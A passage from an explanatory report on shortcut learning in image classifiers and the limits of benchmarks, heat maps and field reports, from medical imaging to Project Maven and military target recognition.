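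Better data collection can remove some of these clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, published in 2023, used networks that each detect one kind of clue. The networks could predict the label from image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such a test can rule out only the clues that the researchers thought to look for.

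A model can perform worse even on new data from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, developed a COVID-19 model on data from 9,860 patients and obtained an AUC of 0.76, but the AUC was 0.67 on a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution. The collection periods overlapped, but the second ran almost eleven months longer. Changes in the virus, the patients or their treatment could therefore have contributed to the drop, which is not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

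### Sepsis alerts

Epic, which sells medical records software, also supplies hospitals with a model that uses patients' records, rather than images, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model's first version applied one formula with fixed coefficients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (April 2026) reports that this version performed poorly in independent evaluations, the best known of which is by Wong and colleagues, from 2021. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026), external validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

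This range shows that a result from one hospital was a poor guide to the next, but it does not show that the model had learned a shortcut. The results could also vary because hospitals treat different patients and may define sepsis differently. Evaluators also differ in how they score a model that updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay. Many score each patient once, for example by using the highest prediction, which can give a different AUC from scoring every prediction.

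Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which trains on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems. Staff received a lot of alerts, and precision was low, so many of them were false. The study advises every hospital to validate the model locally.

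The higher AUCs don't show that the second version performs better at unfamiliar hospitals. If a model has trained on a hospital's own records, a test at that hospital is closer to a test on data from the training collection than to external validation. Retraining may still be the right remedy, but an army could use it only where it can collect and label local data before it needs the system.

A shortcut could also remain after retraining. The second version's inputs include medicines and procedures, so it might learn to recognize that doctors already suspect an infection, much as the skin-cancer model mentioned earlier learned from the ink on suspicious lesions. The model could then have a high AUC but be most accurate for patients whose doctors already suspected an infection and therefore needed it least.

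### The case that benchmarks still rank models correctly

Benchmarks might still be useful even if accuracy falls at new sites. A program manager choosing between two contractors needs to know which model is better, and a benchmark may rank the models correctly even if both scores are too high. The best evidence for this comes from studies of ordinary photographs.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then ran existing models on 10,000 of the new images. Every model was less accurate than on the original test, by 11 to 14 percentage points in most cases, and the best model's accuracy fell from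 83 to 72 percent.

The order of the models hardly changed, though. The model in first place moved to third and the one in fourth place moved to first, but both had started within half a point of each other. A straight line predicts the new score well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70 percent on the original test would score about 57.5 percent on the new one, and a model that scored 80 percent would score about 68.6 percent. Each additional point on the original test therefore corresponded to about 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, each additional point corresponded to about 1.69 points.

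Recht and colleagues considered three causes for the lower scores. Chance could not explain the drop, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. The second possible cause was that developers had tuned models to the old test for years. If so, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. That left a difference between the images. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidates from their new photographs, the models' scores returned almost exactly to the original level. A small change in how people select pictures can therefore lower a model's score by more than ten points, even when they are trying to keep the test the same.

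Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern under larger changes. They compared many models on their original tests and on shifted data, including satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. Models with higher accuracy on the original data usually had higher accuracy on the shifted data too, whatever their architecture, training set size or length of training. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, the models lie close to a rising line, which gives the phenomenon its name. They also found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for a collection of tissue slides.

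Accuracy on the line is a serious objection to the argument about shortcuts. If models commonly gained accuracy by exploiting clues that fail elsewhere, the models that score highest on the original test should often score lower than others on the new one.

### Whether those tests could have exposed a shortcut

The rebuilt ImageNet test reveals little about whether models rely on shortcuts, because Recht and colleagues deliberately collected its images in the same way as the originals. If Flickr users tend to photograph cows on grass, most cows in both tests will be on grass, and a model could use the grass to identify them in either test.

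Satellite and wildlife images from new places are a harder test, but the clue may still predict the label in them, as Salaudeen and colleagues argued in the criticism mentioned above. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), states that for a test to be valid, the link between the clue and the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak at the new site.

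The second tank example shows how much a clue must weaken before the models change order. On the original test, the model that follows the ground scores 95 percent and the hull-only model scores 75 percent. Suppose that at a new site the ground matches the vehicle in 85 percent of pictures. The first model drops to 85 percent and the second stays at 75 percent. The first model is still more accurate, so the line through the two models slopes up. It slopes down only if the ground matches the vehicle in fewer than 75 percent of pictures, when the hull-only model becomes more accurate.

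Accuracy at new sites can therefore rise with benchmark accuracy even when models rely heavily on a shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues showed that this pattern, known as accuracy on the line, disappears when a benchmark meets the conditions for revealing such reliance, as Colored MNIST is designed to do. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the pattern. According to Stanford HAI, the audit drew on DomainBed and WILDS, two suites that researchers commonly use to measure how well models cope with new settings.

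They recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and avoid averaging results over several datasets, since an average can hide the result from a dataset that exposes a shortcut. They suggest looking for suitable data from events that broke an old pattern, such as a pandemic. For a target-recognition system, a sudden change in an enemy's camouflage might be such an event.

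Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed with several real-world datasets that models with higher accuracy on the original data can have lower accuracy on shifted data. In those cases, anyone who selects models by their original accuracy will miss the ones that do best on shifted data. Such a downward slope doesn't prove that the models rely on a shortcut, because Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce one.

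The two sides partly answer different questions. Miller and colleagues measured what usually happened under the changes that researchers had collected, while Salaudeen and colleagues asked whether those changes could have exposed a shortcut. The second argument does not show that harmful reversals are common. If researchers keep only the benchmarks on which accuracy on the line fails, they can use them to compare methods but not to estimate how often such failures occur. Knowing what usually happens may be good enough for a system that sorts holiday photographs, but it is less reassuring for a weapon, because an opponent can look for the unusual case and create it.

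### Finding the cases where better models do worse

A rising line can also hide reversals within a single test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data unlike the training data.) It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same data and measure each one's accuracy on held-back data from the original sites.
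2. Run every model on every example from the new site and record which answers are right.
3. Fix a number of examples, say 1,000, and search for the set of that size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with original accuracy. The search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step.
4. Check the chosen set on models that played no part in the search.

The method needs correct labels from the new site and a lot of computing (up to 4,200 models for one dataset), but it doesn't need a list of suspected clues.

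The largest effect was in chest X-rays. The researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, and tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86, a clear case of accuracy on the line. On a subset of 55,000 test images it was −0.60, so models with higher original accuracy tended to do worse. On the other 16,433 images, those models must have done better by enough to outweigh the result on the majority.

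The next table gives each dataset's largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, the researchers' threshold for an inverse relationship.

| Task | Examples from the new site | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal chest X-ray | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic or harmless online comment | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumor in tissue slide, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
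| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumor in tissue slide, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Animals in wildlife-camera pictures | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Checking the subset on separate models guards against finding a strange pattern just by searching long enough. The pattern remained, though weaker, when the models used for the search and the check came from different architecture families. Random subsets showed the same rising line as the full data. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the method isn't simply collecting difficult or randomly mislabeled images.

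That last check does not exclude systematic differences in labeling. If two hospitals use different standards to label images as normal or abnormal, the models that learned the first hospital's standard best could do worst on the disputed images from the second. Zech and colleagues found that X-rays from Mount Sinai were labeled as pneumonia more liberally than the others in their data. Labeling differences seem unlikely to explain a reversal on 77 percent of the X-rays, but they could contribute.

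The subsets sometimes suggest what went wrong. In the wildlife pictures, the method selected partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, and left out bobcats in daylight at the center of the frame, which resembled the training images. In the X-rays, patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were overrepresented, and the mix of sexes and races also differed. These differences don't identify the feature the models relied on. The researchers also asked other AI models to describe how the selected images differed, but the answers were not reliable.

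A news item from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the best models at one hospital, though not all, were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at another. A correlation of −0.60 is a tendency with many exceptions, and it doesn't show whether the better models trailed by one point or by 30. A buyer would still need each candidate's accuracy on the subset.

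Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets, and found no inversion. The correlations for these models on the selected images ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution against interpreting this as robustness. The original and new images may have been equally unfamiliar to the models, or the models may have seen both, since many of the datasets are public. In either case, the test would not compare accuracy on familiar images with accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

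### What a result at a new site leaves open

An evaluator can't tell from a fall in accuracy alone why a model does worse at a new site. The cause could be a shortcut, sicker or healthier patients, a different camera or a different labeling rule, or several of these at once. Accuracy can also rise at a new site. Zech and colleagues give the example of a model trained and tested on carelessly labeled images, which might do better at a hospital where a physician had picked out clear cases.

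To identify a shortcut, researchers needed a second experiment that changed the suspected clue and little else. In the pneumonia study they changed the division of sick patients between hospitals, and in the COVID-19 study they swapped the markers. The sepsis results include no such experiment, so they support a conclusion about reliability but not about its cause.

A model's accuracy at one new site may also differ from its accuracy at others. Zech and colleagues cite a model for eye disease whose AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across external hospital systems. A test result applies only to the copy of the model tested, because the same training process can produce copies that score alike on a benchmark but perform differently at new sites.

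Collecting and labeling data at many sites is expensive, so researchers have developed methods that estimate a model's accuracy from unlabeled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail on datasets where groups of examples differ by a strong spurious correlation. Five of the methods ranked the models reasonably well on a set of pictures divided by type of object, without such a correlation. The estimates are therefore least dependable when a model relies on spurious correlations, which is the fault that concerns a buyer here.

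Good results at new sites can be misleading too, because some shortcuts work in many places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at unfamiliar hospitals. If either correlated with COVID-19 at both the training and new hospitals, a model could use it and still score well. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. This is plausible, since half the performance had already disappeared and some of the rest could come from clues like these, though they did not measure how much.

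Testing at new sites is least likely to catch a misleading clue that comes from the normal handling of the problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" in the NIH collection show the tube. A network that learned to spot tubes could do well at hospital after hospital, because doctors elsewhere use them too. It would fail on newly arrived patients who had no tube yet, for whom a warning would be useful. Similarly, a model that recognized missile launchers by the support trucks parked around them could pass at every training range and miss a launcher hidden on its own. Testing at more ranges would not expose the fault unless the test images included launchers without their trucks.

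## Evidence from explanation methods such as heat maps

Accuracy scores can't reveal a shortcut that works at every test site. Explanation methods offer another way to look for it. They estimate which parts of an input led a trained model to its answer. The most familiar output is a heat map, which overlays bright colors on the influential parts of a picture. Developers present these maps as a sign of quality. *Exploring SAR ATR with Neural Networks*, by Melzer, Severa and Vineyard, for example, lists them first among the traits beyond accuracy that radar classifiers need for operational use. The research supports a much weaker conclusion than "the model recognizes tanks," which a program manager may infer from seeing the color fall on the tank and not on the sand.

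### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, is one of the most common methods. It works on convolutional networks, whose last layers hold a stack of small grids, each recording where in the picture one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a chosen label, such as "tank", would change if the values in each grid rose slightly, and uses the result as that grid's weight. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and stretches the sum to the picture's size.

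Stretching a coarse grid into a larger heat map makes the map look more precise than it is. *O'TRAIN* (2021), a classifier for telescope images, stretches an 8-by-8 grid to 32 by 32 pixels. Many modern networks would shrink a radar image 128 pixels wide to a 4-by-4 grid, so one grid square could cover part of a vehicle and the ground beside it.

A heat map also shows which pixels influenced the network's output, but not which features in those pixels the network used. If the map highlights a tank, the network might be using the shape of the hull or only the tank's brightness.

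### A worked Shapley calculation

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are parts of the picture and the winnings are the model's score for the correct label. The method adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each part raises the score.

Suppose a radar image has three parts: target, shadow and background. A tester replaces the missing parts with faint noise and records these invented scores:

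- nothing: 0
- target alone: 4
- shadow alone: 1
- background alone: 2
- target and shadow: 6
- target and background: 8
- shadow and background: 3
- whole image: 10

| Order in which the parts arrive | Target adds | Shadow adds | Background adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, shadow, background | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Target, background, shadow | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shadow, target, background | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Shadow, background, target | 7 | 1 | 2 |
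| Background, target, shadow | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Background, shadow, target | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The background raises the score by 2 points when it is added before the target and by 4 when it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 3 points. The three Shapley values always add up to the score for the whole image, so the background accounts for 30 percent of that score.

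Removing the background here lowers the score from 10 to 6, which changes the answer only if another label then scores higher. A share of 30 percent therefore doesn't mean that accuracy would fall by 30 points without the background. The values also depend on what the tester puts in place of a missing part, since the network may react to the filler.

### The photographer's tag

The best-known success of heat maps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network first trained on a much larger collection, and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. They did about equally well on horses, with average precision (a summary of precision and recall) of 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5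 percent for the older classifier.

The researchers made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the pixels by passing it back through the model layer by layer. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's copyright tag. Nobody had reported the tag in years of using the benchmark.

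The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The older classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's answer barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labeled the car a horse.

The network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 types of object. They found it with a program that groups maps with similar patterns for a person to inspect. One group of airplane maps highlighted the edges of the pictures. The network needed square pictures, so the software had filled the empty margins by repeating the border pixels, which usually made the margins plain blue in airplane pictures. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output. The horse maps alone would have given a buyer good reason to prefer the network, but not to assume it was free of shortcuts.

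### Explanation studies of MSTAR

Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a radar classifier in 2018. According to Shaya's summary, the classifier scored 97.6 percent on MSTAR but relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Heiligers and Huizing also reported 97.2 percent accuracy with only the target visible, so a classifier could do almost as well without the clutter.

Li and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much eight networks relied on each of the three parts in the example above. Clutter accounted for between 27 and 50 percent of the total. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, also had the highest clutter share, at 50 percent, while the vehicle contributed only 27 percent. Another network scored 97.2 percent with a clutter share of 27 percent. The network that relies more on clutter therefore ranks higher on the benchmark, by one percentage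 point.

The researchers traced part of the problem to a clue described earlier, each vehicle type's typical ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness (the signal-to-clutter ratio). When they rescaled the clutter so that this ratio varied randomly within the same narrow range for every type, the networks relied less on clutter. Networks with many parameters still relied on it, probably because rescaling changes the clutter's brightness but not its texture.

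The exact shares are uncertain. The vehicle outlines came from computer models that don't always match the radar image, so some echoes from the vehicle may count as clutter. But the masking experiments, which have different weaknesses, also found that networks use the ground.

*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), a Fraunhofer conference paper, reports the opposite, that its MSTAR network used only the target and that clutter "plays no role". (LIME and SHAP estimate each part's influence from the model's outputs for altered copies of the input, and SHAP approximates Shapley values.) This network may have relied on clutter less than others, but "no role" is hard to accept when clutter made up more than a quarter of the total in all eight networks that Li and colleagues tested.

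A heat map could also easily mislead if a network relies on the signal-to-clutter ratio. The ratio depends on both the vehicle and the background, but the map might center on the vehicle because changing the vehicle's brightness changes the ratio.

Some radar researchers treat a heat map's highlighting of the background as a defect of the map. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares six methods and finds that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights the background, which it attributes to the way radar forms images. That may be right, but the network may also have been using the background in those images. The paper favors methods whose maps cover the target. If developers choose a method for that reason, a map that lands on the target gives a buyer very little evidence that the network relies on the target.

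### Can explanations reveal a clue nobody suspects?

In most of the successes, researchers either suspected the clue or recognized it once they saw it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who do not already suspect a clue. They used hand X-rays labeled by bone age, knee X-rays labeled by arthritis severity, and photographs of dogs labeled by breed. In each collection, they added a clue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slightly blurred background.

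They then confirmed that the models had learned the clue by adding it to images that a model had not assigned to the marked class and counting how many switched to that class. They classed a model as defective if more than 85 percent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did for every clue. This gave them models whose faults they knew for certain, which is rarely possible with a real product.

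The tests covered four kinds of heat map, but not Grad-CAM or Shapley values. On tagged images, the defective models' maps resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, with similarity scores from 0.47 to 0.88 (1 means identical). For the blur, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.35, so even a tester who knew about the blur would have had trouble seeing it in the maps.

The maps also gave false alarms. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal models that ignored it, so a bright patch on a tag doesn't prove that the model relies on the tag.

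The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They warned some participants about possible spurious clues. The participants saw heat maps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced an answer, a "concept" score (how much the model responds to a feature the tester names), or no explanation. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

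| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept score | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both the warning and the concept score rejected the defective model. That score requires someone to name the suspected clue in advance. The heat maps did lower unwarned participants' rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, but a middling rating would not stop a purchase.

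### Replies and newer methods

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three planted clues, they used pictures of simple shapes to train 100 models that relied on the clue and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model relied on the clue. On models left out of its training, the classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time with heat maps and 80 to 89 percent with influential training images, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

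This result is consistent with the user study, because the maps can contain a pattern that a person can't see. But it doesn't give a buyer a ready-made test. The classifier learned from dozens of models with the same planted clue, which someone had to choose beforehand, while a program manager usually has one model with an unknown fault.

More recent experiments also depend on planted clues. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a patch marked pictures of dogs in the training data, and the researchers then put the patch on test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the model called more of these ships dogs, and the maps increasingly highlighted the patch. The method worked on pictures chosen to contain the clue. For visible clues, Adebayo and colleagues similarly recommend using an input that contains the suspected clue and making the map for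 the label it points to. For the tank classifier, that means using a picture of a truck on sand and making a map for "tank".

*Learn to Rank* (2026) shows how a first heat map can mislead. The researchers added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and retrained the model, which then recognized all the sunglasses pictures that had a circle. The first map highlighted ordinary features of the sunglasses. The highlighting moved to the circle only after the researchers refined the map in up to five further steps, using the retrained model itself. The first map came from a separate network that had learned to explain the original model, so this failure may be specific to that design. It could matter in practice if a contractor retrains a classifier but keeps the old explanation tool.

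Other work tries to rely less on a person inspecting images one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models over a whole dataset. This method could miss a clue whose position changes from image to image. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses that case by allowing for several clues in different places, then intervenes inside the model to test whether the regions it found affect performance.

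*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, offers the most direct way to test a suspected clue. It lists candidate clues and looks for training examples that contain a clue but don't have its usual label. If the model gives the usual label more often on these examples than when the clue is absent, a second stage tests the model on altered versions of the text. In the tank example, the first stage would check whether the model calls trucks on sand "tanks" more often than trucks on grass. This requires some examples of trucks on sand, which the contractor's first collection lacks.

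### From a heat map to a test

An alarming heat map shows a tester what to change in the image. If it highlights the ground, the tester can replace the ground and see whether the model's answer changes. In the horse study, editing the tag confirmed the suspicion raised by the map. Cui, Yang and colleagues make a similar point about radar in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping*, noting that a map shows what mattered in the current image but not what would happen if the image changed.

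A reassuring map, with the color on the target, is weaker evidence because a model that relies on a shortcut can often produce one too. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that half of all candidate models rely on a shortcut, and that a reassuring map appears for 90 percent of the sound models and 60 percent of the others. Seeing such a map would lower the chance that a model relies on a shortcut only from 50 to 40 percent (0.6 ÷ 1.5). The chance would fall even less if the developer chose which maps to show, because almost any model produces a few reassuring ones.

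## Reports from military trials and field use

Reports from trials and wars show how military systems perform in use, which is closer to what a program manager needs to know than how a model behaves in laboratory tests with heat maps and altered images. But most of these reports give one or two percentages with no sample size, and several conditions usually changed between the good result and the bad one. Such a report can be decent evidence that a system was brittle, but it may reveal little about whether the system relied on a shortcut.

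### The Air Force missile trial

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well at first, when its sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data, but its confidence in its answers was 90 percent.

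The 90 percent was the program's confidence while it was getting most answers wrong. People who retell the story often mistake it for an earlier test score, as if accuracy had fallen from 90 to 25 percent. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the first sensor. Air Force Times later described the 25 percent as a result in "real conditions", but the original story mentions only a test.

The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together. The angle alone could explain the result, since a 45° change cut accuracy to an average of 26 percent in Shaya's radar experiment. The number of missiles might matter too. If each overhead image contained four missiles and the program had learned to expect one, it could find a quarter of them however well it coped with the new angle. (That is an invented possibility. Simpson did not explain how the testers counted correct answers.)

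A shortcut could also produce these figures. In the second tank example, a predictor that followed the ground was 25 percent accurate and 91 percent confident. But a network that had never seen a missile from above might be just as overconfident. Simpson blamed "the wrong training data", which fits either explanation. The trial is fair evidence of brittleness, because a senior official was describing his own service's failure, but it is almost no evidence of a shortcut. To find the cause, the testers would have had to change the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles one at a time.

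### Eight Marines and a DARPA detector

DARPA's Squad X program included a system to warn infantry of approaching people. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test of it, based on an account by Phil Root, a DARPA official. According to Task & Purpose's summary, *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box and one approached behind a stripped fir tree.

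Eight attempts are a small sample, but the detector probably did not miss all of them by chance. A detector that caught one in three such approaches would miss all eight only about 4 percent of the time ((2/3)⁸). This assumes the attempts were independent, which is not entirely true because two Marines shared a box.

More seriously, the account gives no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally that day, and without one, the result could have come from a system that detected nobody at all.

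If the system did work on people walking normally, its training data were too narrow. This differs slightly from learning a shortcut, because an upright, walking figure is a real sign of a person. The data included too few other signs, much like those of a classifier trained only on side views of hulls. The box and the tree also hid most of the body, leaving less for any detector to find, although a sentry would probably have noticed a box moving across open ground. The story is good evidence that people can quickly find gaps in a detector's training, but it is weak evidence about current systems. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't represent what AI could do even in 2023.

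### Project Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence. Every US combatant command now uses it. Maven's accuracy figures are the most extensive public record of how a military recognition system performs in different places.

Bloomberg published the best-known accuracy figures for Maven in 2024, and later accounts of them differ. York (2024), in a Kyiv Independent story on Maven's mixed results in Ukraine, reports that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven does so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* applies the first two figures to "objects" in general. Air Force Times puts Maven's accuracy below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. None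 of the three reports how well people do in snow, so Maven's drop might be partly because tanks in those pictures are hard for anyone to see.

Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson gave more detail in her 2026 book *Project Maven* and in interviews, including one with The Wire China. The table also includes figures from two reviews of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026) and *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), and from *Operationalizing Project Maven*, an early article in Trajectory Magazine.

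| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One week into the first combat trials | About 80% accurate | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30% | The Wire China |

The first two rows could both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose an area contains 100 people and vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 90 things that are neither. It has found 80 percent of the people and vehicles, but 90 of its 170 detections, or 53 percent, are wrong. Trajectory Magazine doesn't explain what its figure measures.

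*Point, click, destroy* recounts that early algorithms in Somalia labeled clouds as flying school buses. False detections could also be numerous enough to overwhelm an analyst. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometer. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometers would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 real vehicles and the software found 60 percent of them, only 30 of its 1,030 detections, or about 3 percent, would be correct.

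The drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines looks most like the contractor's tank problem, since the background changed from dusty yellow ground to green jungle. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too. The networks might have relied on the dusty ground, or they might never have learned what the new objects looked like. People may also be harder to see against jungle. A test that put the same objects on both backgrounds would help separate these explanations, but nobody has published one.

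In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognize tanks, could not tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, and missed objects in snow. The US military gathered satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had its vendors retrain the algorithms. Manson says the scores began to recover but gives no final figure. Kraus says that by May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending possible targets to the Ukrainians.

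The recovery is good evidence that a lack of suitable training data caused part of the failure. It doesn't show whether the old networks had relied on desert backgrounds or had been trained without pictures of tanks in snow, because new pictures would help in either case. Retraining could even introduce a new shortcut. In pictures of a column, tanks stand in a line on a road, and a network might learn to use the line to identify them. There is no public evidence that this happened.

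The evidence for Maven's successes is also anecdotal. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike, while the software took less than one second on the same video. In Somalia, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human analyst had seen, as Manson recounts in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). These cases show that the software can help, but not how often it misses people.

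Together, the reports are strong evidence that Maven's accuracy dropped when conditions changed, because the drop occurred in several places and accuracy improved with local data. They don't establish that Maven relied on a shortcut. They are also less independent than they look, since nearly all the figures come from Manson's reporting or from Bloomberg, where Manson works.

### Target recognition on drones

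Figures from 2025 and 2026 on drones that recognize targets themselves are scarcer. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the autonomous drones the US is developing. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to recognize Chinese warships. In a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the algorithms sometimes identified a destroyer, but Manson gives no success rate. Part of the trouble was fitting the software to different companies' drones, which is not a recognition problem. Sea spray on a boat's camera could also make the software lose track of a ship, a sensor problem that a second lens might solve.

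The clearest recent figure for Ukraine comes from Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone maker Aero Center. He told Military Times, in a 2026 story, that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. His estimate comes without a count of flights or targets, but it is more believable because he sells such drones and has little reason to understate their performance. However, camouflage hides the target itself, so even a network with no shortcut would probably have a low rate. Matviyuk considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives against targets that are not camouflaged.

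### The network that learned the weather

The most famous story of a military neural network learning a shortcut is probably untrue. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network perfectly classifies photographs held back from training but fails on new ones. Someone notices that the photographer took the tank pictures in one kind of weather and the empty scenes in another, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

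Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the tank story and looks for a source, but none of them leads back to a report of the experiment. The oldest written version is from 1992, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells the story without using that word. In their version the tanks were in sunshine, but in a 1998 version they were under clouds. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed differences in how the film was developed. Another author blamed the angle of the shadows, because the Army had used the range only in the morning. A 2002 university lecture set the story in the Gulf War and added robot tanks that started firing on hazy days.

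Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall built a system at Philco-Ford to recognize tanks in aerial photographs and published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal later recalled that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Gwern found that the project's image processing removed differences in overall brightness, so the system probably could not have learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

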